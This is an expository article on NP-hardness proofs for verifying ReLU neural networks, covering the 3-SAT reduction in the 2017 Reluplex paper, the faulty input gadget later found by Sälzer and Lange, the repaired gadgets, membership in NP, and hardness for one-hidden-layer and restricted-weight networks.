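# NP-hardness proofs for ReLU network verification and the networks they construct

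## Verifying a ReLU network, and what NP-hard means

Neural network verification means proving that a network has a stated property on every input from a permitted set, or finding an input that violates it. An aircraft maker might want proof that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Tests alone cannot provide that proof, because the permitted inputs usually form a continuous range and any finite number of tests leaves nearly all of them untried. Since 2017, a series of papers has proved that verification is NP-hard for networks built from one simple function, the ReLU. Roughly, this means no program can be both correct and fast on all such networks unless a long-standing conjecture about computation is false. The proofs rely on networks that researchers designed to imitate logic formulas, not networks trained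 on data.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A *ReLU network* passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to the total. If the total is positive, the neuron is *on* and outputs the total to the next layer. Otherwise it is *off* and outputs 0. The network's output here is a weighted sum with no ReLU.

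Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

At (0.75, 0.5), both totals are 0.25, so both neurons are on and y = 0.5. At (0.5, 0.25), the first total is −0.25 and the second is 0.25, so only the second neuron is on and y = 0.25.

A *verification query* consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a property of the output. The query is *safe* if the output satisfies the property for every permitted input and *unsafe* if at least one permitted input produces an output that violates it. The task is to decide which. For example, the permitted inputs could be all points with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the property could be y ≤ 1.

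Bounding each neuron separately is not enough to prove the property. The largest value of h₁ is 1, at (1, 1), and the largest value of h₂ is also 1, at (1, 0), so this method shows only that y cannot exceed 2, while the property needs a bound of 1. The two neurons never reach their maximum at the same input, but showing this requires considering them together.

A ReLU network can be verified by going through its *activation patterns*. An activation pattern lists which ReLUs are on and which are off at a given input, so two ReLUs have four possible patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, each max(0, t) becomes either t or 0, and the output becomes a linear formula.

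| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1, at (1, 0) |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 | 1, wherever x₁ = 1 |

(The rows overlap where a total is exactly 0, which is harmless because on and off give the same value there.) The largest output is 1, so the query is safe. If the property were y ≤ 0.9 instead, the query on the same network would be unsafe, because the input (1, 0) gives an output above 0.9.

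Queries about real systems have the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 trained networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of their queries permits every input in which the other aircraft is at least about 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The property is that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500. Another common query concerns robustness, for instance whether small changes to an image can change a classifier's label for it. The permitted inputs are then a small box around the original image, and the property is that the label stays the same.

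A *complete verifier* is a program that answers every query correctly if it has enough time. Checking the activation patterns one by one, as in the table, gives a complete verifier. Bounding each neuron separately leaves some safe queries undecided, so that method is incomplete. Checking every pattern can take too long, because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical complete verifiers skip most of these cases when they can. The hardness theorems concern whether any method could avoid this rapid growth in work on every query.

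### 3-SAT and the classes P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the running time grows with the length of the instance, which is the number of symbols needed to write it down. In verification, the instance is the whole query, including every weight of the network. A problem is in the class *P* if some program answers every instance correctly in polynomial time, meaning at most about sᵏ steps for an instance of length s, where k is a fixed number.

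Computer scientists usually treat P as the class of problems that a computer can feasibly solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists several reservations about this. For example, a running time of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · s is polynomial, but no machine could ever finish the computation.

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside P is *3-SAT*. An instance is a formula made of clauses, each with three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses a formula with three clauses, which looks like this with the variables renamed:

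(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes all the clauses true at once. Here the answer is yes, because setting b and c to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever a and d are. Setting a and c to true and b to false fails because it makes the second clause false. Each clause rules out two of the sixteen possible assignments, and no two clauses rule out the same one, so ten remain. Trying all sixteen takes a minute. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

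However, checking a proposed assignment is easy even for a huge formula, because a program only has to check that each clause contains a true literal. *NP* is the class of problems in which every yes-instance has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. The definition does not require certificates for no-instances, and no single assignment can show that a formula is unsatisfiable.

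The class *coNP* contains the problems in which every no-instance has a short certificate. For example, the problem "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP because one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

A *reduction* is a fast procedure that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Suppose a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula into a verification query that is unsafe exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Anyone with a fast complete verifier could then solve 3-SAT fast by translating the formula and running the verifier. So verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, apart from the time the translation takes. The translation must go from 3-SAT to verification, because a translation the other way would only show that a good 3-SAT solver could serve as a verifier.

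A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the early 1970s that satisfiability of logic formulas is NP-complete. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so reducing it to another problem is enough to prove that problem NP-hard. Katz and colleagues published such a reduction for ReLU network verification in 2017, and others later corrected an error in it.

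If a problem is NP-hard, a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so NP-hardness alone does not prove that a problem is slow to solve. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* describes the question, which was still open in December 2026, and the $1 million prize for answering it. Every statement below that no fast verifier exists assumes that P ≠ NP.

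### Why "unsafe" has a short proof

A violating input proves a query unsafe, because anyone can run the network on it and check the output. The point (1, 0) was such an input for the property y ≤ 0.9.

A certificate has to be short, but inputs are real numbers, so a violating input could have too many digits to serve as one. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use the activation pattern as the certificate instead. It takes one bit per ReLU, so 300 bits for one of the aircraft networks. The checker fixes each neuron as on or off according to the pattern, which leaves a single row of the table. Checking whether some point satisfies that row's linear inequalities and breaks the property is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. If the row contains a violating input, it also contains one with reasonably few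 digits, because a linear function on a bounded region takes its largest value at a corner, and the corners have short coordinates. Either kind of certificate therefore works, and "is this query unsafe?" is in NP.

The obvious proof that a query is safe is the complete table, which can have 2ⁿ rows. Many safe queries have much shorter proofs. In the example, if bounding each neuron separately had given 1, the proof would have taken two lines. But nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for *every* safe query. Deciding whether a query is safe is coNP-complete, which means that the problem is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it. A kind of proof that was always short would therefore imply that NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt.

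The difference matters when reading the literature because papers pose the question in opposite ways. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) ask whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given region, and their result is NP-completeness. When that region holds the bad outputs, "yes" means unsafe. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) asks whether the network maps all permitted inputs into a region of good outputs, so "yes" means safe, and the corresponding result is coNP-hardness. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) covers both versions for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. For these networks, deciding whether some input gives exactly 0 is NP-complete, and deciding whether every input gives at least ½ is coNP-complete.

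A complete verifier takes the same time to answer "unsafe?" as "safe?", because swapping yes and no turns the answer to one into the answer to the other. But the evidence it can provide depends on the result. If the network is unsafe, the verifier can print an input that anyone can check, while a result of "safe" may depend on a very long case analysis.

### The worst input and the worst network

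Both verification and complexity theory deal in worst cases, and the two are easy to confuse. Write N for the network, X for the set of permitted inputs and Q for the set of outputs that satisfy the property. A query is safe when

∀x ∈ X: N(x) ∈ Q

or in words, for every permitted input x, the output N(x) satisfies the property. The network is fixed and the inputs vary. A single bad input makes the query unsafe, even if a million random tests would miss it. This is the worst case that an engineer with one network cares about.

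The hardness theorem, if P ≠ NP, has a different form. For a query of length s,

∀V ∀k ∃(N, X, Q): V answers (N, X, Q) wrongly, or takes more than sᵏ steps

For every verifier V and every exponent k, there is a query that V gets wrong or cannot finish within sᵏ steps. The network can vary along with the rest of the query, so this is a statement about the *worst case over networks*, meaning the verifier's performance on the hardest network anyone could write down.

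The theorem's quantifiers put the verifier before the query, so the hard query may depend on the verifier, and a query that is hard for one program may be easy for another. The theorem does not give one network that is hard for every program. For a single query, no such network can exist, because either the program that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" answers it correctly at once.

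Something similar holds for any fixed list of networks. Sälzer and Lange point out that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, because the number of activation patterns is then bounded too. For the 45 aircraft networks, the limit is 300 ReLUs. Answering queries about those networks is therefore formally an easy problem, but the running time has a constant factor of up to 2³⁰⁰, which makes the guarantee worthless in practice. NP-hardness describes growth over an infinite family of networks, and neither it nor membership in P determines how long one particular network will take to verify.

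A hardness theorem about trained networks would need a further restriction:

∀V ∀k ∃(N, X, Q) with N trained: V answers (N, X, Q) wrongly, or takes more than sᵏ steps

This does not follow from the theorem above, which leaves open whether any of the hard queries involve networks that training produces. NP-hardness also doesn't imply that the cases we meet in practice are hard. The general 3-SAT problem is NP-hard, but programs quickly solve large classes of practically interesting formulas.

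The 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues uses two kinds of network. Its proof uses *constructed networks*, whose weights are set by a formula in the reduction. Its experiments use *trained networks*, whose weights come from fitting data, normally by gradient descent (many small adjustments that each reduce the error). Katz and colleagues report that their program could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs in the trained networks, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. Nine years later, Bournez and colleagues caution that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks. It is still an open question what the proofs about constructed networks imply for trained ones.

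## 2017 to 2021: the Reluplex proof, its error and its repair

The first hardness proof, a reduction from 3-SAT, is in an appendix to the 2017 paper in which Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, the verifier they ran on the aircraft networks. The reduction turns a formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, together with a set of bad outputs. The query is meant to be unsafe, meaning that some input produces a bad output, exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

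The 2017 reduction does not work because a mistake in one gadget makes every query unsafe, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The theorem is still true, and two correct versions of the reduction appeared in 2021, both of which keep most of the original construction.

### From a formula to a network

A *gadget* is a small group of neurons that performs one logical step. If we assume for now that every input is exactly 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues need only three gadgets.

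*Negation* computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1.

*Disjunction* handles one clause. If the clause's three literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the gadget computes

c = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

When all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and c is 0. When one, two or three literals are 1, the ReLU's input is 0 or less, so the ReLU outputs 0 and c is 1.

*Conjunction* adds the clause outputs. With m clauses, y = c₁ + … + cₘ, and the bad output is y = m. Each clause output is at most 1, so the sum reaches m only if every clause is true.

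Sälzer and Lange illustrate the construction with a formula of four variables and three clauses, the first of which contains X₁ twice:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₁) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network for this formula computes

c₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₁)

c₂ = 1 − max(0, 1 − (1 − x₀) − x₁ − (1 − x₂))

c₃ = 1 − max(0, 1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − x₃)

y = c₁ + c₂ + c₃

and y = 3 is the bad output. The table follows two assignments through it.

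| x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ | True literals in each clause | c₁, c₂, c₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |

The assignment in the top row satisfies the formula, so the network produces the bad output. The other assignment makes the second clause false, so y is only 2.

The same table shows why the clauses need ReLUs. Without them, the network could only add up the true literals. The satisfying assignment has five and the failing one has three, so a test for "exactly 3" would accept the failing assignment and reject the satisfying one. The extra true literal in the third clause would offset the missing one in the second. The ReLU prevents this by capping each clause's value at 1.

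The 2017 proof correctly shows that the construction is efficient. Each clause needs one ReLU, and writing down the weights takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

### What happens at one half

A real query describes its permitted inputs with linear inequalities, and any linear inequality that holds at two points also holds at every point between them. If a query permits both x = 0 and x = 1, it also permits x = ½. Linear inequalities therefore cannot restrict x to just 0 and 1, the two values that the reduction needs.

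Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 break the reduction if it uses only the three logic gadgets. If every input is ½, each literal is also ½, negated or not, because 1 − ½ = ½. Each clause then sums to 1½, which the ReLU caps at 1, so y = m. The query is therefore unsafe for every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

Katz and colleagues knew that they had to exclude such inputs. They permit every x from 0 to 1 and attach a fourth gadget to each input:

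g(x) = max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

Here ε is a small positive number. An output now counts as bad only if g(x) also lies between 0 and ε for every input x. They meant this condition to hold only when x is within ε of 0 or 1, and wrote that this was "straightforward to show".

The claim is false. With ε = 0.1, the gadget's output falls from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.1, stays at 0 until x = 0.9, and rises back to 0.1 at x = 1. These values all lie between 0 and 0.1, so the condition excludes no x from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange pointed this out in 2021 with the counterexample x = 2ε, where the gadget outputs 0. They added that for any ε up to ½, every x from 0 to 1 satisfies the condition.

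A formula with one variable is enough to see the damage:

(X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X)

The first clause requires X to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and its query should be safe. The 2017 proof also relaxes the condition on y from y = m to m(1 − ε) ≤ y ≤ m, because inputs near 0 and 1 give clause values that are only near 0 and 1. With two clauses and ε = 0.1, y must be between 1.8 and 2.

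| x | c₁ | c₂ | y | g(x) | Bad output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | no |

The two inputs that stand for truth values behave correctly, but every x between ⅓ and ⅔, such as ½, also meets both conditions. A correct verifier would answer "unsafe", so anyone relying on the reduction would conclude that the formula is satisfiable.

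The error remains even under the definitions of 3-SAT that require three different variables in each clause. Three variables give eight possible clauses that contain each variable once, negated or not. Each clause rules out a different one of the eight assignments, so the formula containing all eight clauses is unsatisfiable. With every input at ½, each clause still outputs 1, and y = 8.

The 2017 reduction therefore maps every formula to an unsafe query. A verifier's answer is then the same whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the reduction does not show that verification is hard. The error does not affect Reluplex itself, because Katz and colleagues proved separately that its rules give correct answers, and their results on the aircraft networks do not depend on the hardness proof.

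Sälzer and Lange found a related fault in how a 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska converts real numbers to truth values. The proof uses only the sign of a number, so −3 and −1 would both count as false. If a later neuron adds 2 to each, they become −1 and 1. A network that adds values together can therefore distinguish two inputs that the proof treats as the same. Sälzer and Lange repaired only the Reluplex proof, on the grounds that fixing the other would bring no new insight.

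### The repaired gadget

Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty gadget with

b(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and require b(x) = 0. This works because b(x) = 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. To prove it, split the number line at ½:

- If x < ½, only the first ReLU is on, and b(x) = (½ − x) − ½ = −x. This is 0 only at x = 0.
- If x ≥ ½, the first ReLU outputs 0, and b(x) = (x − ½) − ½ = x − 1. This is 0 only at x = 1.

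The two ReLUs together compute the distance between x and ½, and 0 and 1 are the only real numbers exactly ½ away from ½, so the query no longer has to restrict its inputs. The query also has no ε, and the condition on y is again y = m.

An output is bad if b(xᵢ) = 0 for every xᵢ and y = m. If some assignment satisfies the formula, entering it as zeros and ones makes every b(xᵢ) equal to 0 and every clause output equal to 1, so y = m and the query is unsafe. Conversely, if the query is unsafe, some input produces a bad output. Each xᵢ must then be 0 or 1, so the input encodes an assignment. For such inputs every clause output is 0 or 1, and they can add up to m only if all of them are 1, so the assignment satisfies the formula.

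The violating inputs are therefore exactly the satisfying assignments. The three-clause formula has eight satisfying assignments, so its query has eight violating inputs in a four-dimensional input space. For the formula that failed at ½, b(½) = −½, and the query is safe, as it should be.

Katz and colleagues published their own repair in an extended version of the Reluplex paper, which came out while Sälzer and Lange's paper was being processed. They keep the gadget g but now require its output to lie between ε/2 and ε. The raised lower limit excludes the flat stretch in the middle, leaving only x between 0 and ε/2 or between 1 − ε/2 and 1.

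This version leaves some slack in the inputs, so it needs an argument that the slack cannot add up to a false result. Write δ for ε/2. A clause with a true literal outputs at least 1 − δ, so if all m clauses are true, y is at least m(1 − δ). A false clause has three literals of at most δ each and outputs at most 3δ. If even one clause is false, y is therefore at most (m − 1) + 3δ. The two cases stay apart as long as

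m − 1 + 3δ < m − mδ

which simplifies to δ < 1/(m + 3). With three clauses, δ = 0.1 is small enough: y is at least 2.7 when every clause is true and at most 2.3 when one is false. The 2017 proof contains the same calculation, with ε in place of δ. The calculation was correct, but the gadget did not deliver the inputs that it assumed.

A third repair comes from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), a paper on checking whether two networks behave alike. It needs a reduction in which every condition is a strict inequality, and it uses the gadget ε − x + max(0, 2x − 1), whose output must lie strictly between 0 and ε. This turns out to be b(x) + ε, computed with one ReLU instead of two. The 2017 gadget is closely related as well. For x between 0 and 1 and ε up to ½,

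g(x) = max(0, b(x) + ε)

The original mistake involves inputs in the middle of the range, where b(x) + ε is negative. The condition "between 0 and ε" would have excluded these inputs, but the ReLUs in g turn every negative value into 0, which the condition allows.

| Version | Gadget | Required output | Values from 0 to 1 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, 2017 | max(0, b(x) + ε) | from 0 to ε | all |
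| Katz and colleagues, extended version | max(0, b(x) + ε) | from ε/2 to ε | 0 to ε/2, and 1 − ε/2 to 1 |
| Sälzer and Lange | b(x) | exactly 0 | 0 and 1 |
| *Revisiting Differential Verification* | b(x) + ε | strictly between 0 and ε | strictly between 0 and ε, and strictly between 1 − ε and 1 |

The strict version also has a small error, because it requires y to stay strictly below m. The formula with the single clause (X or X or X) is satisfiable, but any x close to 1 gives the clause an output of exactly 1, so y = m = 1 and the condition fails. Raising the limit from m to m + 1 fixes this, because y can never exceed m. Formulas with three different variables in each clause are not affected.

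One objection to all these networks is that they aren't pure ReLU networks. Some of their hidden neurons, such as the one for negation, pass on their total unchanged. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, the journal version of their paper, answer this with the identity

t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t)

Two ReLUs can therefore replace any such neuron. For t = −2 they output 0 and 2, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first to recover −2. The network grows, but it computes the same function, and the problem remains NP-hard when every hidden neuron is a ReLU.

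### Why the faulty gadget mattered so much

The hardness depends on the gadget that failed, which was meant to force each input to be 0 or 1. Another reduction by Sälzer and Lange shows this by removing the ReLUs from the clauses. The only ReLUs left are in the gadgets that restrict the inputs, and the problem is still NP-hard. Each clause now outputs the sum of its literals, and an output is bad if every sum is at least 1 and every b(xᵢ) is 0. Because each clause has its own output, a surplus in one can no longer make up for a shortfall in another.

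If those ReLUs are also removed, answering the query only requires deciding whether some list of numbers satisfies a set of linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. For the formula that failed at ½, the inequalities are 3x ≥ 1 and 3(1 − x) ≥ 1, and x = ½ satisfies both. Fractional truth values for a formula can be found in polynomial time, but requiring every value to be 0 or 1 makes the problem as hard as 3-SAT. In this construction, the two problems differ only in the ReLUs.

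The journal version of this proof introduces a new gap. It requires only that the gadget outputs sum to 0 and leaves the inputs unrestricted. But b(½) = −½ and b(1½) = ½, so the outputs for two forbidden inputs can cancel. Restricting the inputs to values from 0 to 1 closes the gap, because b(x) is never positive in that range, so the sum can be 0 only if every term is 0. The 2021 version checks each gadget separately and does not have this problem.

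### Membership in NP

Katz and colleagues claimed that the problem is NP-complete, so they also had to prove that it belongs to NP. That proof was flawed too, because it uses the violating input as the certificate but gives no limit on the number of digits in it.

The missing limit matters because some network outputs require very precise inputs. A chain of 100 neurons that each double their input multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰, so an output of exactly 1 requires an input of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which takes 100 binary digits to write. That length is acceptable for 100 neurons, but the proof needs to rule out a network of that size whose only violating inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ digits, or infinitely many. Sälzer and Lange judged that the argument as it stood did not even show that a computer could find every unsafe query by searching through candidate inputs with no time limit.

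Their repair uses the activation pattern as the certificate, as the previous section described. The proof writes the query as a list of equations and inequalities, with one variable for each input and each neuron. Everything in this list is linear except the ReLUs. For a ReLU with total t and output h, the certificate contains one bit, and the checker replaces h = max(0, t) with

- t ≥ 0 and h = t, if the bit says "on"
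- t ≤ 0 and h = 0, if the bit says "off"

The result is a linear program about as long as the query. Any solution of this program is a real violating input, because h equals max(0, t) under either replacement. Conversely, if a violating input exists, running the network on it shows which ReLUs are on, and the input solves the linear program for that pattern. A query therefore has a certificate that works exactly when it is unsafe.

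The single clause (X or X or X) gives a small example. Its repaired network has three ReLUs:

p = max(0, ½ − x)

q = max(0, x − ½)

r = max(0, 1 − 3x)

An output is bad if p + q − ½ = 0 and 1 − r = 1. The certificate "p off, q on, r off" leads to the linear program

½ − x ≤ 0, p = 0

x − ½ ≥ 0, q = x − ½

1 − 3x ≤ 0, r = 0

p + q − ½ = 0, 1 − r = 1

The last line requires q = ½, so x = 1. This satisfies all the inequalities, and three bits have proved the query unsafe.

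The clause (not X or not X or not X) adds a fourth ReLU, s = max(0, 3x − 2), and the conditions become b(x) = 0 and y = 2 − r − s = 2. The query should now be safe, so the conditions must fail in all 16 activation patterns. Four of these patterns each occur over a range of inputs.

| Range of x | ReLUs that are on | b(x) = 0 requires | y = 2 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to ⅓ | p, r | x = 0 | x = ⅓ |
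| ⅓ to ½ | p | x = 0 | nothing more |
| ½ to ⅔ | q | x = 1 | nothing more |
| ⅔ and above | q, s | x = 1 | x = ⅔ |

In the first and last rows, the two conditions contradict each other, and in the middle rows, the required x lies outside the range. Of the other twelve patterns, two fit only x = ½, where b(x) is −½, and ten fit no input. Establishing that the query is safe required checking every pattern.

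In 2021 Sälzer and Lange wrote that they knew of no argument limiting the size of the violating input. In the journal version a year later, they found that their own repair provides one. By a standard theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial size. For instance, a solution at a corner of the feasible region solves k linear equations in k unknowns, and each of its coordinates is a ratio of two determinants. If the coefficients are whole numbers of at most d binary digits, each determinant has at most about k(d + log₂ k) binary digits. The certificate that Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017 is therefore valid. The 2017 proof lacked this step, and according to Sälzer and Lange the extended version of the Reluplex paper still lacks it.

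The theorem about linear programs requires rational coefficients. The 2021 paper defined a network's weights as real numbers, and the journal version changed this to rational numbers. The restriction excludes no network used in practice, since a computer stores every weight with finitely many digits.

There is a tempting shortcut to the same result. Engineers often translate verification queries into mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers, and the decision problem for those is known to be in NP. Katz and colleagues used such a translation to run the commercial solver Gurobi on two of the aircraft networks. For a ReLU with total t and output h, a typical version adds a variable s and a switch w that must be 0 or 1:

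h − s = t

0 ≤ h ≤ M(1 − w)

0 ≤ s ≤ M·w

If w = 0, then s = 0 and h = t, so the ReLU is on. If w = 1, then h = 0 and t = −s, so it is off. The constant M must be at least |t| for every permitted input. Sälzer and Lange object that such a constant is guaranteed to exist only if the permitted inputs are bounded. That is a reasonable assumption about real queries, but the theorem also covers queries with unbounded inputs, including the ones that their own reduction builds.

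The journal version extends the pattern-guessing proof to every piecewise linear activation function, meaning one whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. The certificate then records which piece each neuron is on. *Revisiting Differential Verification* adapts the method to strict inequalities, which linear programs do not normally allow. It adds a margin to each strict inequality and maximizes the margin. If the maximum is above 0, the strict inequalities have a solution.

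The same paper found that the length limit was also missing from an earlier proof about equivalence checking, the problem of deciding whether the outputs of two networks ever differ by more than a set amount. It closed this gap with the activation patterns of the two networks. It then used its strict version of the reduction to prove that finding an input on which two ReLU classifiers choose different labels is also NP-complete.

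### Few ReLUs make the problem easy

Sälzer and Lange's result for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, mentioned in the previous section, is a corollary of the repaired membership proof. With k ReLUs, trying every activation pattern means solving 2ᵏ linear programs. If each takes at most sᶜ steps for a query of length s, where c is a fixed number, the total is at most about

2ᵏ · sᶜ

The total is polynomial when k is bounded. It stays polynomial if k grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log₂ s, because 2ᵏ is then at most a fixed power of s.

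The network can still have any number of inputs, outputs and neurons that pass on their totals unchanged, because these only make the linear programs longer. The verifier also does not have to try both settings of a ReLU if a quick calculation of bounds shows that it is always on or always off for the permitted inputs. Only the *unstable neurons*, which are on for some permitted inputs and off for others, have to double the number of cases.

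Exhaustive search is practical only for small k. If each linear program takes a millisecond, a query with 20 unstable neurons takes about 17 minutes, and one with 40 takes about 35 years.

The corollary does not conflict with NP-hardness, because the constructed networks grow with the formula. For n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange's network has 2n + m ReLUs, not counting any that replace unchanged totals. The example with four variables and three clauses has 11 ReLUs, which makes 2,048 activation patterns, while the formula has only 16 assignments. Trying every pattern is a much slower way to solve 3-SAT than trying every assignment, so the corollary, with its exponential factor, gives no shortcut.

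Sälzer and Lange concluded that the number of ReLUs makes verification hard, and they asked whether limiting some other feature, such as the number of inputs, would also make it easy. The same 2021 paper shows that limiting the number of layers is not enough, since the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, as long as that layer can be as wide as the formula requires.

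## 2018 to 2024: hardness with one hidden layer, three weight values and approximate answers

The repaired proof shows that no fast program can verify every ReLU network, unless P = NP. It leaves open whether the difficulty comes from some unusual feature of the constructed networks, such as their several layers or their particular weights. If so, people could avoid the difficulty by training only networks without that feature. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers showed that verification stays hard under a series of such restrictions, and also when an approximate answer is enough.

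A hardness theorem for a small class of networks is stronger than one for a larger class that contains it, because the hard networks also belong to the larger class. But some of these restrictions make the constructed networks look less like ordinary ones, even though they are simpler.

### One hidden layer

Sälzer and Lange compress their repaired network into a single hidden layer with one output. Negation no longer needs its own neuron, because a clause's ReLU can read 1 − x directly, through a weight and a bias. The output neuron then adds and subtracts the ReLUs:

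y = Σᵢ [max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − Lⱼ)

The first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the m clauses, and Lⱼ is the sum of the three literal values in clause j. The network therefore has 2n + m ReLUs. In the query, each input can take any value from 0 to 1, and the bad output is y = n/2.

As in the repaired gadget, each pair of ReLUs in the first sum computes an input's distance from ½, which is at most ½ and equals ½ only when the input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts a positive amount for every clause whose literals add up to less than 1. So y never exceeds n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The earlier version needed a separate output for each variable to check this, but here y alone is enough because no term can exceed its maximum to offset a shortfall in another.

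The unsatisfiable formula from the previous section, (X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X), becomes

y = |x − ½| − max(0, 1 − 3x) − max(0, 3x − 2)

| x | 0 | ⅓ | ½ | ⅔ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −½ | ⅙ | 0 | ⅙ | −½ |

The output would have to reach ½ to be bad, and its maximum is ⅙, so the query is safe.

The margin of ⅓ in this example holds for every unsatisfiable formula. Let D be the sum of the distances from each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Rounding the inputs gives an assignment that makes some clause false. The literals of that clause add up to at most 3D, so y loses D in the first sum and at least 1 − 3D in the second. The total loss is always at least ⅓. The property "y ≤ n/2 − ⅓" therefore holds for all permitted inputs exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and the query no longer depends on y reaching an exact value.

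This result makes the constructed network look more ordinary, because people do train networks with one hidden layer and one output and ask whether the output stays below a limit. Its wiring is still unusual, since 2n of the ReLUs have only one input each and the others have at most three.

### Fewer connections and fewer weight values

Verification is also NP-hard when no ReLU combines two inputs. The reduction in the previous section that removed the ReLUs from the clauses already shows this, since each remaining ReLU depends on a single input.

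If every hidden neuron has to be a ReLU, Sälzer and Lange need neurons that read two values. They split the clause gadget into three steps:

c = max(0, 1 − max(0, max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂) − q₃))

The innermost ReLU outputs 1 only if q₁ and q₂ are both 0. The next one keeps that 1 only if q₃ is also 0, and the outermost one reverses the result. Limiting every neuron to two inputs also requires a separate output for each clause, because a neuron that added up all the clauses would have m inputs.

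These restrictions make the networks less like typical trained networks, because in a standard fully connected layer every neuron receives every value from the layer before. The theorems show that sparse wiring does not make verification easy.

The networks so far use only a few weight values, such as −1, 0, ½ and 1. Sälzer and Lange concede that this exact combination may be unlikely in real applications, so they prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational numbers c and d.

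The case c = d = 1 shows the idea. The gadget

1 − max(0, −x) − max(0, x) = 1 − |x|

is 0 exactly when x is 1 or −1, so 1 can stand for true and −1 for false. The literal X then has the value 1 − max(0, −x), which is 1 or 0, and "not X" has the value max(0, −x). The clause gadget works as before, and no weight or bias other than −1, 0 and 1 appears.

For other values of c and d, true becomes 1/c and false becomes −d/c². With c = ½ and d = 2, for example, true is 2 and false is −8. The construction gets the other constants it needs by multiplying by −c repeatedly, which gives the network eight layers. The printed formula for the general clause gadget has a sign error, which makes a true literal raise the input to the clause's ReLU instead of turning the ReLU off. Multiplying each literal by −c once more corrects the error.

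If c = d, the construction can avoid zero weights too. The network then contains two copies of each neuron, and a later neuron that should receive no input from the pair gives one copy the weight c and the other −c. Extra inputs, which the query fixes at particular values, cancel unwanted biases in a similar way. The resulting network is fully connected, like many trained networks, but its neurons come in identical pairs whose outputs have to cancel exactly.

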